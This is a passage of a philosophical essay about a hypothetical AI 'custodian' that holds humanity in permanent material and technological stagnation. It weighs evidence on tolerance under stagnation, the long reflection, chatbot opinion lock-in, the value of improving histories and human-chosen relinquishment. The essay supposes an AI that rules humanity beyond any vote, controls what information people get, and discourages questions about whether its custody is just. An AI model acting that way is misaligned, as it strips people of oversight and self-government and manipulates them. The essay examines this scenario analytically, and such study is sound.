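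Some attitudes have improved throughout a period of economic stagnation. Gallup found that 29 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1972 and 48 percent in 1991, almost exactly the period when Friedman says the country's social fabric frayed. Approval then jumped to 64 percent by 1997, when incomes were growing again, so growth may have sped up a change that did not depend on it.

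### Japan and the Great Depression

Japan is the longest modern example of a rich economy that hardly grows. Since the early 1990s, its income per person has risen by less than 1 percent a year, and average pay stayed almost flat for three decades. Japan kept universal health insurance and one of the world's lowest murder rates. For most of that time, there was little sign of the retreat into intolerance that Friedman's theory predicts. The number of foreign residents more than tripled. In national surveys led by the researcher Saori Kamano, support for same-sex marriage rose from 51 percent in 2015 to 65 percent in 2019. But groups that harassed Korean residents did appear, and parliament passed a law against hate speech in 2016.

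In July 2025, the nationalist party Sanseito won 14 seats in Japan's upper house with the slogan "Japanese First". By then, prices had been rising faster than wages for three years. No such breakthrough had happened while the economy was flat. The falling standard of living may have contributed, though immigration had also risen quickly. Japan is only one country, and it was not frozen, since its people kept getting better medicine and phones and could watch attitudes change abroad.

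Friedman calls America in the 1930s his major exception. Incomes collapsed, yet Congress created federal old-age pensions and unemployment insurance, and gave workers a legal right to organise. He suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that people felt they shared the same fate.

The exception looks less complete when we consider who was excluded. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and with them about two thirds of Black workers. Officials deported hundreds of thousands of people of Mexican descent or pressed them to leave, and many of them were US citizens. Americans shared more with each other and shut others out, and Chinoy and colleagues find much the same mixture among zero-sum thinkers today. This also fits Buchanan and Powell's claim that danger narrows the circle of moral concern, though people inside the circle may treat each other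 better as it narrows.

### People who are provided for

The evidence suggests that moral progress depends more on security than on growth. Losses, hunger and crises have repeatedly made people less tolerant, whereas slow growth in safe, rich countries has had small or undetectable effects. On this reading, a custodian that provided generously would remove most of the known causes of persecution. The dangerous time would be the start of custody, when people had just lost their governments, their jobs and perhaps many of their relatives. An AI that made living standards fall and then froze them would create the worst of the conditions described here.

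Some findings probably don't carry over to custody, because many studies observe people who compete for jobs and pay taxes to support strangers. If machines do all the work, immigrants can't take anyone's job, and taxpayers don't have to pay to help the poor. Economic models have the same limit. *Stability of zero-growth economics analysed with a Minskyan model* (2017), which simulates an economy with cycles of debt, finds that an end to productivity growth would raise the share of output that goes to wages and so would not in itself worsen inequality. That is reassuring about a stagnant market economy, but people in custody might not earn wages.

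Rivalry would remain, because people would still want the best houses, the most attractive partners and the custodian's favour, and one person's gain in these contests is another's loss. The anthropologist George Foster, whose work in rural Mexico inspired the research on zero-sum thinking, proposed that villagers saw all good things as limited because their land and herds were limited. If a custodian gave humanity a fixed amount of energy to divide, every extra child in one family would leave less for the others, and zero-sum thinkers would be right. Even where everyone could gain, *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) finds no general reason to expect zero-sum thinkers to do so badly that their way of thinking disappears.

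The custodian could avoid much of this by promising each person a fixed amount instead of dividing a fixed total among everyone. Newcomers and other people's children would then not reduce anyone's share. The closest comparison today is the Gulf oil states. Qatar provides generously for its citizens, but they make up only about a tenth of its residents, and it almost never grants citizenship to the foreigners who do most of the work. Generous provision seems to protect tolerance poorly when people have to share it with whoever joins.

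Over time, a comfortable freeze might become either calmer or more hostile. Chinoy and colleagues found that the upward mobility of people's parents and grandparents affects their views today nearly as much as their own does. The first few generations in custody might therefore inherit some optimism from people who had known growth. Later generations would inherit none, but they would also have no lost growth to resent. Friedman quotes Adam Smith's remark that all people sooner or later "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". He uses it to show that people judge their lives by comparison, but it also suggests that a freeze might trouble people less once nobody expected change. No study has followed a safe and well-fed population through even one century without growth, so the evidence for both possibilities covers far less time than a permanent freeze would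 last.

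## Could a materially frozen humanity still work out what is right?

People living comfortably under a freeze might stay as tolerant as ever and still be wrong about something important, as whole societies once were about slavery. Some philosophers think humanity would have the best chance of finding such mistakes if it spent a very long time thinking before starting its most irreversible projects. If they are right, a halt in technology would not by itself stop moral understanding from growing.

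### The long reflection

In *The precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity proceed in three phases. The first is to reach existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The forum post *What is existential security* explains that the risk has to be so low because even a small, stable yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, for example, adds up to 63 percent over 10,000 years. In the second phase, the Long Reflection, people work out which future would be best, and in the third they set about achieving it. Ord thinks they can act before settling every question, but they need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each bold step that might fix part of the future for good.

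MacAskill described the long reflection more fully in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) quotes at length in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years, or perhaps a million, debating what is valuable, without settling other stars in the meantime. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, spending 10,000 of them this way would be like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life.

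MacAskill would hold back star settlement and anything else that commits civilisation to one path, but not technology in general, because he assumes that people will have far more technology, intelligence and empathy than we do before the reflection starts. AI would do moral philosophy for them, supplying arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while humans kept the final judgment or handed it over very gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

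MacAskill's latest version, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), treats the long reflection as one form of viatopia, an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, technological capability, a low risk of catastrophe, good public debate and a wide range of possible futures. A kind custodian might provide all of these except the wide range of possible futures.

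### Would the reflection become a freeze?

Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that a long reflection would itself stop history. Within a few decades, many small local choices can add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo, as when the world's cities were rebuilt around the car without anyone voting for it. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control ordinary life much more tightly than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says it would deserve the name "world government". People would also get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely.

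The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a related objection in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would be over 360 times larger after 200 years, so people who wanted that long to prepare for radical change would first have to block even modest growth. They also suggest that liberal societies have already spent centuries reflecting on what is valuable, in which case it is unclear what the proposal adds.

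In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender replied that a reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. The response was that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to spend unlimited effort and resources on reversing it. That seems right, but it supports the defender more than Hanson. Over 10,000 years, people could rebuild every city many times, but they could not easily recall probes they had sent to a million stars. A ban on a few such things would leave most of life free to change.

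Hanson's worry that nobody would end the reflection is harder to answer, and MacAskill shares part of it. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill says a world government could lock in a single set of values.

An AI custodian would already be a world government, so people would not need to agree on one. It could allow plenty of variety beneath it. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, that governments often use competition at smaller scales. But the freeze would be even harder to end than Hanson's static regime, because even a unanimous human vote could not lift it.

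Only people who built their custodian on purpose could do much about this. MacAskill, in a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), advises pushing for open-minded and exploratory values if lock-in is coming anyway. For a custodian, that might mean a rule not to interfere in people's moral arguments, and to release people when they had thought it over and asked to be released.

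### What would people have to work with?

The table lists what a long reflection seems to need, drawing on its supporters and critics, and what people in custody could expect.

| Need | Under custody |
|---|---|
| Safety | Probably better than today, if the AI wants people to survive. It could prevent wars, pandemics and asteroid strikes |
| Time | Perhaps a billion years |
| Free inquiry | Plenty under Tegmark's gatekeeper. Less under an AI that fears revolt or wants people to stay as they are |
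| Diversity of views | Possible, though everyone may rely on the same adviser |
| Honest information | Up to the AI, and people may have no way to check |
| New experience | New customs and laws, but few new machines, places or kinds of mind |
| Power to act on the result | Only in matters that the AI leaves to people |

More time may not help much if human brains are the obstacle. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies. We are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, for example, and we don't realise how bad we are. If some of those flaws come from our biology, a ban on enhancement would preserve them. But people with the same kind of brain as Aristotle eventually turned against slavery, so biological limits can't fully explain moral error.

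Safety might even remove one pressure towards moral progress. MacAskill has worried that people will avoid moral truths they would find inconvenient. Goldstein and Salib reply that avoiding them carries risks. A visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his ideas may die there, and his ideas with him. An evangelist who spreads his ideas has to talk to people, some of whom may change his mind. They add that this favours progress only if open exchange tends towards truth and not just catchy ideas. In custody, the AI would feed the visionary, and a community could shut out unwelcome arguments for centuries without becoming poorer or weaker than its neighbours.

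### One adviser for everyone

If people brought their moral questions to the custodian, would they all end up with the same opinions? The best direct evidence concerns today's chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chatbot learns people's beliefs from its training data, repeats them with added authority, and then learns them again from people who have become more confident in them.

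They begin with a mathematical model in which *N* − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, tells the AI what they now believe, and hears back the AI's combination of everyone's beliefs. They treat what they hear as independent evidence, although some of it is their own earlier opinion. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If

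(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the double counting grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth. The condition is less easily met in a large population than it looks, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets bigger.

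Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents' opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. Each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On every topic, the agents converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and a hundred copies of one model probably agree more readily than a hundred humans.

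Finally, they analysed WildChat, about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted the concepts people mentioned, and measured how varied those concepts were. Their main test used the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend in variety also worsened at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though some of their other measures gave less clear results. Among the heaviest users, followed individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant.

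Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. Something else may have changed on the same dates. They also measured which subjects people bring up rather than their opinions, and someone who asks about fewer subjects has not necessarily changed their mind. The evidence is a reason to run the randomised trials they propose, but it does not yet show that chatbots narrow people's opinions.

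The model may be more relevant to custody than the data are. A custodian that learned its ethics from people and then advised all of them could produce this loop, especially if people trusted it more than themselves. If it learned nothing from people (λ₁ = 0), the loop would disappear and the model predicts that everyone would reach the truth. But the model assumes that the AI is honest, which people in custody could not take for granted, and that people keep making new measurements. In ethics, the nearest thing to a new measurement may be finding out what it is like to live under a different rule.

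### Learning by living differently

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) thinks people learn much of their morality this way. She argues that philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, did little to overcome the biases that racism and inequality had built up in America. A slaveholder could evade that rule by saying that he treated his slaves just as he would want a master to treat him. She recommends two other methods: finding and correcting biases, and "experiments in living", in which people try out a new arrangement and see how it goes.

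Anderson's main historical case is what happened after slavery ended. She explains in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) that Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other society that had abolished slavery then experimented with free labour, and that freed people's disputes over its terms shaped what everyone came to understand by freedom. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates after 1838 to farm their own plots, and sugar output fell. Many planters called this a failure, but for the freed people, working for themselves was a large part of what freedom meant. A philosopher in London could hardly have worked that out just by thinking about it.

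This approach also suggests a way to recognise progress without assuming that our own values are correct. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes looking at how a change came about. We have some reason to think new norms are better if people adopted them because of something they learned or discovered, but not if a custodian conditioned people to accept them, even if the norms sound admirable.

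New situations can also make people act on arguments they have long known. Critics had condemned the slave trade for decades before an organised British campaign against it began in the late 1780s. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks the history of abolition shows that moral progress is far from inevitable. A custodian that kept the world peaceful and unchanging would also prevent the kind of upheaval that gave British abolitionists their opportunity.

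Even so, these lessons didn't depend on new machines. Freed Jamaicans changed who worked for whom, using tools they already had. A frozen humanity could try new forms of marriage, schools, ownership and punishment. If 10,000 communities each tried one new arrangement every 25 years, they would run 400,000 experiments in a thousand years. MacAskill also favours political experiments, though Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticises him for saying little about them beyond encouraging cultural and intellectual diversity. The AI might add experiences that no community could arrange, such as a convincing simulation of someone else's life.

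Some moral questions, however, depend on technology. In the 1960s, ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so doctors had to reconsider what death is. Few people would have thought hard about that in 1900. People who never met an uploaded mind might never need to know how to treat one, but they would also have learned nothing useful about a future in which most minds might be uploaded.

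Experiments under custody could also teach people a lot about how to live with one another but very little about whether the custody itself was justified. Anderson holds that people are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected helps to design an experiment and interpret its results. Freed people could insist on this to some extent because planters needed their labour. A custodian needs nobody's labour, so people under custody could not insist in the same way.

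### Moral understanding without power

In Ord's plan, reflection matters mainly because of what people do afterwards, in his third phase. People in custody would never reach that phase. Even if they worked out what is right, they would be confined to the Earth and could apply the answer to only a tiny fraction of the life the universe could support.

That part could still be very important to those living in it. If the custodian let people run their own farms, and they went on raising tens of billions of animals a year in misery, more than 10¹⁹ animals would suffer over a billion years. A change of mind after a thousand years would spare nearly all of them. Changes in how people treat children, prisoners or unpopular minorities could matter for the same reason. This is a strong reason to want moral inquiry to continue even if everything else has stopped, and the only goodwill it requires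 from the custodian is a willingness to leave such matters to people.

Whether people could influence the custodian is much more doubtful. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does humanity's reflecting for it, completing millions of years of human thought in an hour. If the AI may only propose its conclusions and defend them in public, they suspect it might struggle to convince anyone. Under custody, humans would be the ones limited to making proposals, and the precautions that kept the AI's goals fixed might also keep it from listening. An AI that cared a little about what people want might still pay attention, because a view that billions of people had reached after centuries of open argument would be better evidence of their wishes than a hasty petition. It could then change how it used the few resources it spends on them.

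Moral understanding would matter most if the custody ended. People who had spent 10,000 frozen years arguing about what is valuable might use their freedom much better than people released after a decade. Those years would then resemble MacAskill's long reflection, except that nobody would have agreed to it and people would have had worse tools for thinking.

Moral understanding might also be good for people who can do nothing with it. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who was born into slavery, taught that our judgments are up to us even when our bodies and property are not, and that a good life depends on judging well. Someone who accepts this could think that a powerless humanity that understood what was right had achieved one of the most valuable things there is. But people who worked out that their custody was unjust, and that they could not end it, would probably be unhappier than people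 who had never asked whether it was just, and a custodian that wanted contented captives would have a reason to discourage the question.

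## Does it matter that history keeps improving, beyond how good each period is?

Suppose human history consists of four periods of equal length, and we can score how well people live in each. A rising history scores 2, 4, 6 and 8. A flat one scores 5 every time, and a falling one scores 8, 6, 4 and 2. All three total 20, so they are equally good by Ord's method, which measures a future by the area under a curve. Many people would still choose the rising one. If they are right, a freeze destroys something the totals leave out, because it makes the rest of history flat.

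The late nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano defended this choice. *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (Chisholm 1986) sets out Brentano's theory of value. He compared a process that goes from bad to good with its reverse, and held that we are correct to prefer the improving one even when both contain the same sum of good. He called the extra value *bonum progressionis*, the good of progress. He also thought variety was good, which is a second reason to rank the flat history low, since even the falling one varies.

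### The shape of a life

Most of the later debate has been about individual lives. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) asks readers to compare two lives that he supposes contain the same total well-being. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks and ends with success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He thinks most people would call the improving life better.

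Philosophers disagree about why. Michael Slote compares a politician who wins office late, after years out of power, with one who wins it young, loses it and never gets it back. He thinks the late winner is more fortunate, because good things count for more when they come late in life. If later periods of history also count for more, and we weight the four periods at 0.85, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.15, for example, the rising history is worth 21, the flat one 20 and the falling one 19.

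Joshua Glasgow thinks that gains are good and losses are bad in themselves. *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey 2015) quotes him as writing that "it is bad to be worse off than you used to be". The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to add to the total a fraction *β* of the last period's value minus the first's. If *β* is a quarter, the rising history is worth 21.5, the flat one 20 and the falling one 18.5.

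Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. He imagines a politician who doesn't know his own age being offered ten years of success, in either his thirties or his fifties, and suspects the politician wouldn't care which. He thinks an event matters for the part it plays in the story of a life. An election victory can reward years of effort, whereas a lottery win makes the same effort pointless, even if both leave the politician equally well off. Someone can redeem a misfortune by learning from it, but not by learning just as much from an encyclopedia. On this view, we can't judge a history from the scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 alone. We also need to know whether what people did in the hard first period helped to produce the good last one.

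Dorsey tests whether improvement matters in itself by comparing two weekends. In one, he has a great time on Friday and spends Saturday and Sunday recovering from the drink. In the other, he starts Friday with a hangover and has the great time on Sunday. The second weekend improves, but he can't see that it is any better. He concludes that an upward trend is only a sign of something valuable, such as a long project that succeeds. Dunkle (2021), in *Growth and the Shape of a Life*, suggests that the trend is a sign of growth, and that this is why a pauper who becomes a king seems to do better than a king who becomes a pauper. According to Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, a life's shape matters only if the person living it has desires that it satisfies or frustrates.

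If improvement is good in itself, freezing human development anywhere below the highest achievable level loses some of that good. But if improvement is only a sign of other goods that usually come with it, such as projects, growth or satisfied desires, then a freeze loses those goods, and a custodian might leave people some of them.

### Extra welfare in disguise

The hedonist Fred Feldman thinks people prefer lives that get better over time because decline tends to cause unhappiness. People who lose a good job or a good reputation, for example, usually grieve over it. Anyone who imagines a life that gets worse will probably imagine this grief too, even though the stated total of happiness is already supposed to account for it.

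Dorsey replies by comparing O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison, with an invented woman who starts in prison and becomes a celebrated basketball coach. Dorsey thinks her life has something that Simpson's lacks, even if neither of them cares about the direction of their life. Velleman adds that people who prefer the improving life usually say only that it is better for a life to improve, not that a good old age is more intense than a good childhood.

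It is even easier to imagine extra welfare by accident when comparing whole histories. Someone who reads that the fourth period scored 8 after a steady rise may expect a fifth that scores 10, and may expect a falling history to end in extinction. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Endings* describes another mistake, judging a whole life from one's position partway through it. At the midpoint, the rising history has 14 still to come and the falling one only 6. But Masny, in *The Shape of History*, doubts that a bias towards the future explains the intuition that rising histories are better, since people would also hope to learn that some extinct or alien civilisation had improved.

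People's liking for improvement can mislead them. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993), volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. Asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, which contained more pain but ended better. Choosing a rising history over a flat one with the same total is not a mistake of that kind, because it does not reduce the total. But the experiment shows that a strong preference for the rising history is weak evidence that it is better.

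### Does humanity grow up?

A history that keeps improving might not be better for anyone, even if an improving life is better for the person who lives it. Ord compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old, and this kind of comparison is old. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), Gotthold Ephraim Lessing described history as a process of schooling for humanity. His friend Moses Mendelssohn disagreed in *Jerusalem* (1783), arguing that individuals make progress but humanity as a whole only moves back and forth within fixed limits.

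Immanuel Kant replied to Mendelssohn in 1793 that watching humanity climb towards virtue and fall back again might be moving for a while, but that the tragedy would become a farce if it never ended, and any spectator would tire of it. This is a poor argument against a flat history, because a spectator's boredom is no loss to the people being watched, who each live only once.

Mendelssohn's view also suggests a defence of a freeze. Suppose every person's well-being rises from 2 to 4, 6 and then 8 as they learn, find work they like and raise a family, and every generation follows the same pattern. Average well-being then stays at 5 throughout history, though each person's life improves. Someone who values improvement because of what it does for a person would have no objection to this history, so the custodian would only have to let people develop over their own lives.

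Kant argued more convincingly that each generation has a duty to make the next one better, and that people may therefore hope for progress unless someone proves it impossible. *Kant* (Willaschek 2024) describes this belief in progress as morally motivated. An AI that made moral improvement impossible would take away both the hope and the duty. But an AI that froze only technology might leave both intact, since Kant was thinking mainly of justice and lawful conduct, and much less of comfort.

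The comparison with a person's life also breaks down in other ways. Velleman thinks the order of good and bad times makes no difference to a cow, because a cow can't care about its life as a whole. Humanity as a whole can't care about anything either, though many of its members care about its history. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* criticises the claim that a life's shape can be good for someone without being good for them at any particular time. With a history, it is also unclear who would benefit. In *History and Persons*, Kahane applies to past events Parfit's point that who gets born depends on what happened earlier. This implies that most people in a flat history would not have existed in a rising one. If improvement adds value to history, that value has to be impersonal, like the value some people see in a great cathedral apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

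Redemption also applies less well to history than to a single life, because people can redeem their own mistakes but not their ancestors'. People today have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but Masny finds it implausible that this learning cancels what the victims suffered.

### Why a flat history usually means neglect

Masny bases his own account on cases where improvement seems to make no difference. In one, adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick, people live like mayflies, with each generation dying before the next hatches. Storms and earthquakes gradually become rarer, so later generations live better. In the reverse history, the disasters become more common. In another case, culture stays the same for thousands of years while fruit and vegetables slowly become tastier or blander. Masny thinks the improving and declining histories are equally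 good in both cases.

Masny reacts differently to a pair of cases about equality. In *Found Equality*, people begin very unequal and slowly become more equal through chance discoveries of resources that mostly help the poor. In *Lost Equality*, people begin as equals but fail to maintain their equality. Nobody struggles for equality or learns anything in either history, so Velleman's account can't easily explain why *Lost Equality* seems worse. Masny thinks it seems worse because people failed to look after something valuable. He concludes that the shape of history matters only when it involves such failures, whether people neglect a tradition, a great work of art, a shared project or equality itself. Histories that get worse usually contain more of these failures.

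Masny objects to a flat history even though nobody in it loses anything. Some valuable things, such as the Grand Canyon, need only protection, but a living practice has to change to survive. He takes this point from Scheffler, who wrote of cultures that "survival is successful change". People keep up the fight against malaria by looking for new treatments, for example, and if they do this well, malaria usually declines. So when nothing has improved for many generations, somebody has probably neglected or obstructed something. Knutzen remarked that people who care only about conserving valuable things could accept a static culture forever. Masny answers that there would nearly always be something wrong with such a culture.

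Masny doesn't discuss AI, but his account applies to an AI custodian, which would destroy much of what it wanted to preserve if it tried to keep people exactly as they were in 2030. His account also distinguishes between flat histories that look identical on a graph, because a failure counts only if it results from what some agent did or didn't do. An AI closing the laboratories would probably count, but bad weather would not.

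The account faces two difficulties as an argument against a freeze. The first is that rapid growth also destroys things worth keeping. Masny accepts that people have reason to regret some effects of the Industrial Revolution, such as the loss of local ways of speaking, although it was good overall. About 84 percent of people lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and fewer than 10 percent do now. A freeze at a comfortable level would save some languages and crafts that further growth would have destroyed, without keeping most people in extreme poverty as a freeze in 1820 would have. The second difficulty is double counting. If we have already counted the end of science as a loss, we can't count it again as the reason a flat history is bad, unless we think the neglect is an extra evil on top of the lost science.

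### What about the people at the bottom?

If history keeps improving, earlier generations are worse off than later ones. In 1784 Kant found it strange that they should toil so that only the last generation could live in the finished building. Herder, his former student, thought it absurd that all the others should exist for the sake of the last, and held that each people finds happiness in its own way. Reviewing Herder's work, Kant asked whether happy Tahitians who spent thousands of centuries in peaceful idleness would be any better than happy sheep on the same island. His Tahitians were a European fantasy, but they are close to a population in comfortable custody, and he evidently thought that their happiness alone gave them little reason to exist. *Kant's Theory of Progress* (McCloughan 2003) makes a strong case for Kant and pays particular attention to his dispute with Herder. Herder's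 position is more attractive on this point, because a happy person who will never improve anything is still worth more than a sheep.

The formula for gains and losses has the same problem as Kant's theory. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the scores of the four periods, then

(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) + *β*(*v*₄ − *v*₁) = (1 − *β*)*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + (1 + *β*)*v*₄.

Adding a bonus for the rise is therefore the same as giving the welfare of the earliest people less weight and that of the last people more. This might be acceptable within one life, because the same person gains and loses, but between generations it looks like favouritism. If *β* were more than 1, making the first people happier would make history worse, so anyone who rejects that has to keep *β* no higher than 1.

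This limit settles some otherwise difficult comparisons. Imagine a custodian that could let people live at 8 for four periods, but releases its cures gradually so that they live at 2, 4, 6 and 8. The total falls from 32 to 20, and the bonus for rising is at most 6, so the rationed history is clearly worse. Rising scores of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 total 7, or at most 8.5 with the bonus, far below the 20 of a flat history at 5. So a free humanity that improved forever but stayed badly off would do worse than people under a moderately generous custodian.

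Masny objects in principle to rationed progress. He thinks that making early people worse off does not by itself make a history better in any respect, but anyone who values the pattern of improvement itself has to say that it makes the history better in one respect. His own account avoids this problem because a custodian that hid cures would not be conserving anything.

Fairness can also be a reason to prefer the flat history. If we give priority to people who are badly off by adding up the square roots of the scores, the flat history comes to about 8.94 and the rising one to about 8.69. But this does not justify a freeze at a low level, because the people who lived at 2 in the past gain nothing if everyone after them also lives at 2.

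### A freeze at 1 and a freeze at 9

The bonus for rising would need to be very large to change the assessment of the permanent freezes considered earlier. In the earlier example, humanity could live at 10 and has a billion years left. If each century is scored, a free humanity that climbs from 1 to 10 totals about 100 million, and with *β* below 1 the bonus adds less than 9.

The value of improvement has to grow with the length of the history to matter over such a long time. Improvement could, for example, add a fixed percentage bonus to the value of any history that keeps rising until it reaches the ceiling. The table shows the share of value that a permanent freeze loses if this bonus is zero, 20 percent, or 100 percent. At 100 percent, improvement would be as valuable as everything else in history combined.

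| Level at which the custodian freezes life | No bonus | Bonus of 20% | Bonus of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 50% | 58% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 55% |

A freeze at 1 already loses so much that the bonus adds little. The bonus matters much more for a freeze at 9, but only because the table uses the same bonus for the short climb from 9 to 10 as for the long one from 1 to 10. If the bonus is proportional to the climb, a freeze at 9 loses 12 percent instead of 25 with the smaller bonus, and 19 percent instead of 55 with the larger one.

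Greaves's two thresholds for an existential catastrophe were losses of 50 and 90 percent. If a free humanity were sure to reach the ceiling, a freeze at 1 would be almost exactly at the stricter threshold, and even a tiny bonus for improvement would push the loss past it. Under the same assumption, a freeze at 9 would lose more than half only if improvement added over 80 percent to the value of history, even if the short climb to the ceiling earned the full bonus. So counting a comfortable freeze near the ceiling as an existential catastrophe, even by the looser threshold, would require valuing improvement almost as much as everything people would enjoy, know and achieve in a billion years.

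## Would a freeze that humans chose be better?

People could also freeze their own development, and some have argued that they should freeze part of it. A freeze that stops the same things for the same length of time loses the same amount of value whoever imposes it. A chosen freeze can therefore be better only if it is narrower or shorter than an AI's, or if choosing it has value of its own.

### Giving up dangerous technologies

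Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop certain technologies. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and a bomb needs rare materials. By contrast, companies were developing the newer technologies for profit, and Joy feared that knowledge alone would one day be enough to cause mass destruction.

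Joy considered two alternatives before concluding that people would have to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge. The first was to settle space, but he asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, and suspected that the settlers would take their problems with them. The second was to build shields, such as the tiny machines that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed to protect the biosphere as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that these machines might attack the biosphere itself.

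Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States did this without waiting for other countries, because such weapons take enormous effort to invent but little to copy, so its own research might have armed its enemies. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. Joy admitted that a ban on the newer technologies would be harder to verify, because genetic engineering looks much the same whether it is for a weapon or a medicine. Inspectors would have to enter private companies, and scientists would have to report colleagues, sometimes at great personal sacrifice.

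Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that every stockpile its members had declared had been destroyed.

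The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks people who advocate giving up advanced technologies say too little about how to achieve it. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he predicts that if the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

### Policing everyone

Bostrom thinks that giving up technology in general would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he asks how people could safely go on inventing if some discovery let a few individuals devastate civilisation. He concludes that they would need police who could stop almost any such act before it happened, and a world authority that could make every country cooperate.

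Bostrom's illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output.

Many innocent people could still suffer. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. He also expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If all 8,000 became plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, compared with about 11 million prisoners of all kinds in the world now.

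This system is meant to make research safe, so in principle it would freeze very little, but whoever ran it could use it to freeze much more. Bostrom accepts that if a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never let people try alternatives. Waiting for a clear danger before building the system might not work, because building it would take years and the warning could be as short as a few hours. He suggests reducing the risk of abuse by dividing control, so that the system works only when several independent parties agree.

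Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complained that the post presents Bostrom as advocating positions he only analyses.

### A world state with no neighbours

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that people who turn to a world government for protection may create something worse than the danger they wanted to avoid. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he asks why totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life, have not lasted longer. He blames succession rather than poverty, since Stalin and Mao were very secure while millions of their subjects starved. Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng were less willing than the rulers before them to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for totalitarianism, largely because officials could see that people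 in freer countries were richer and happier.

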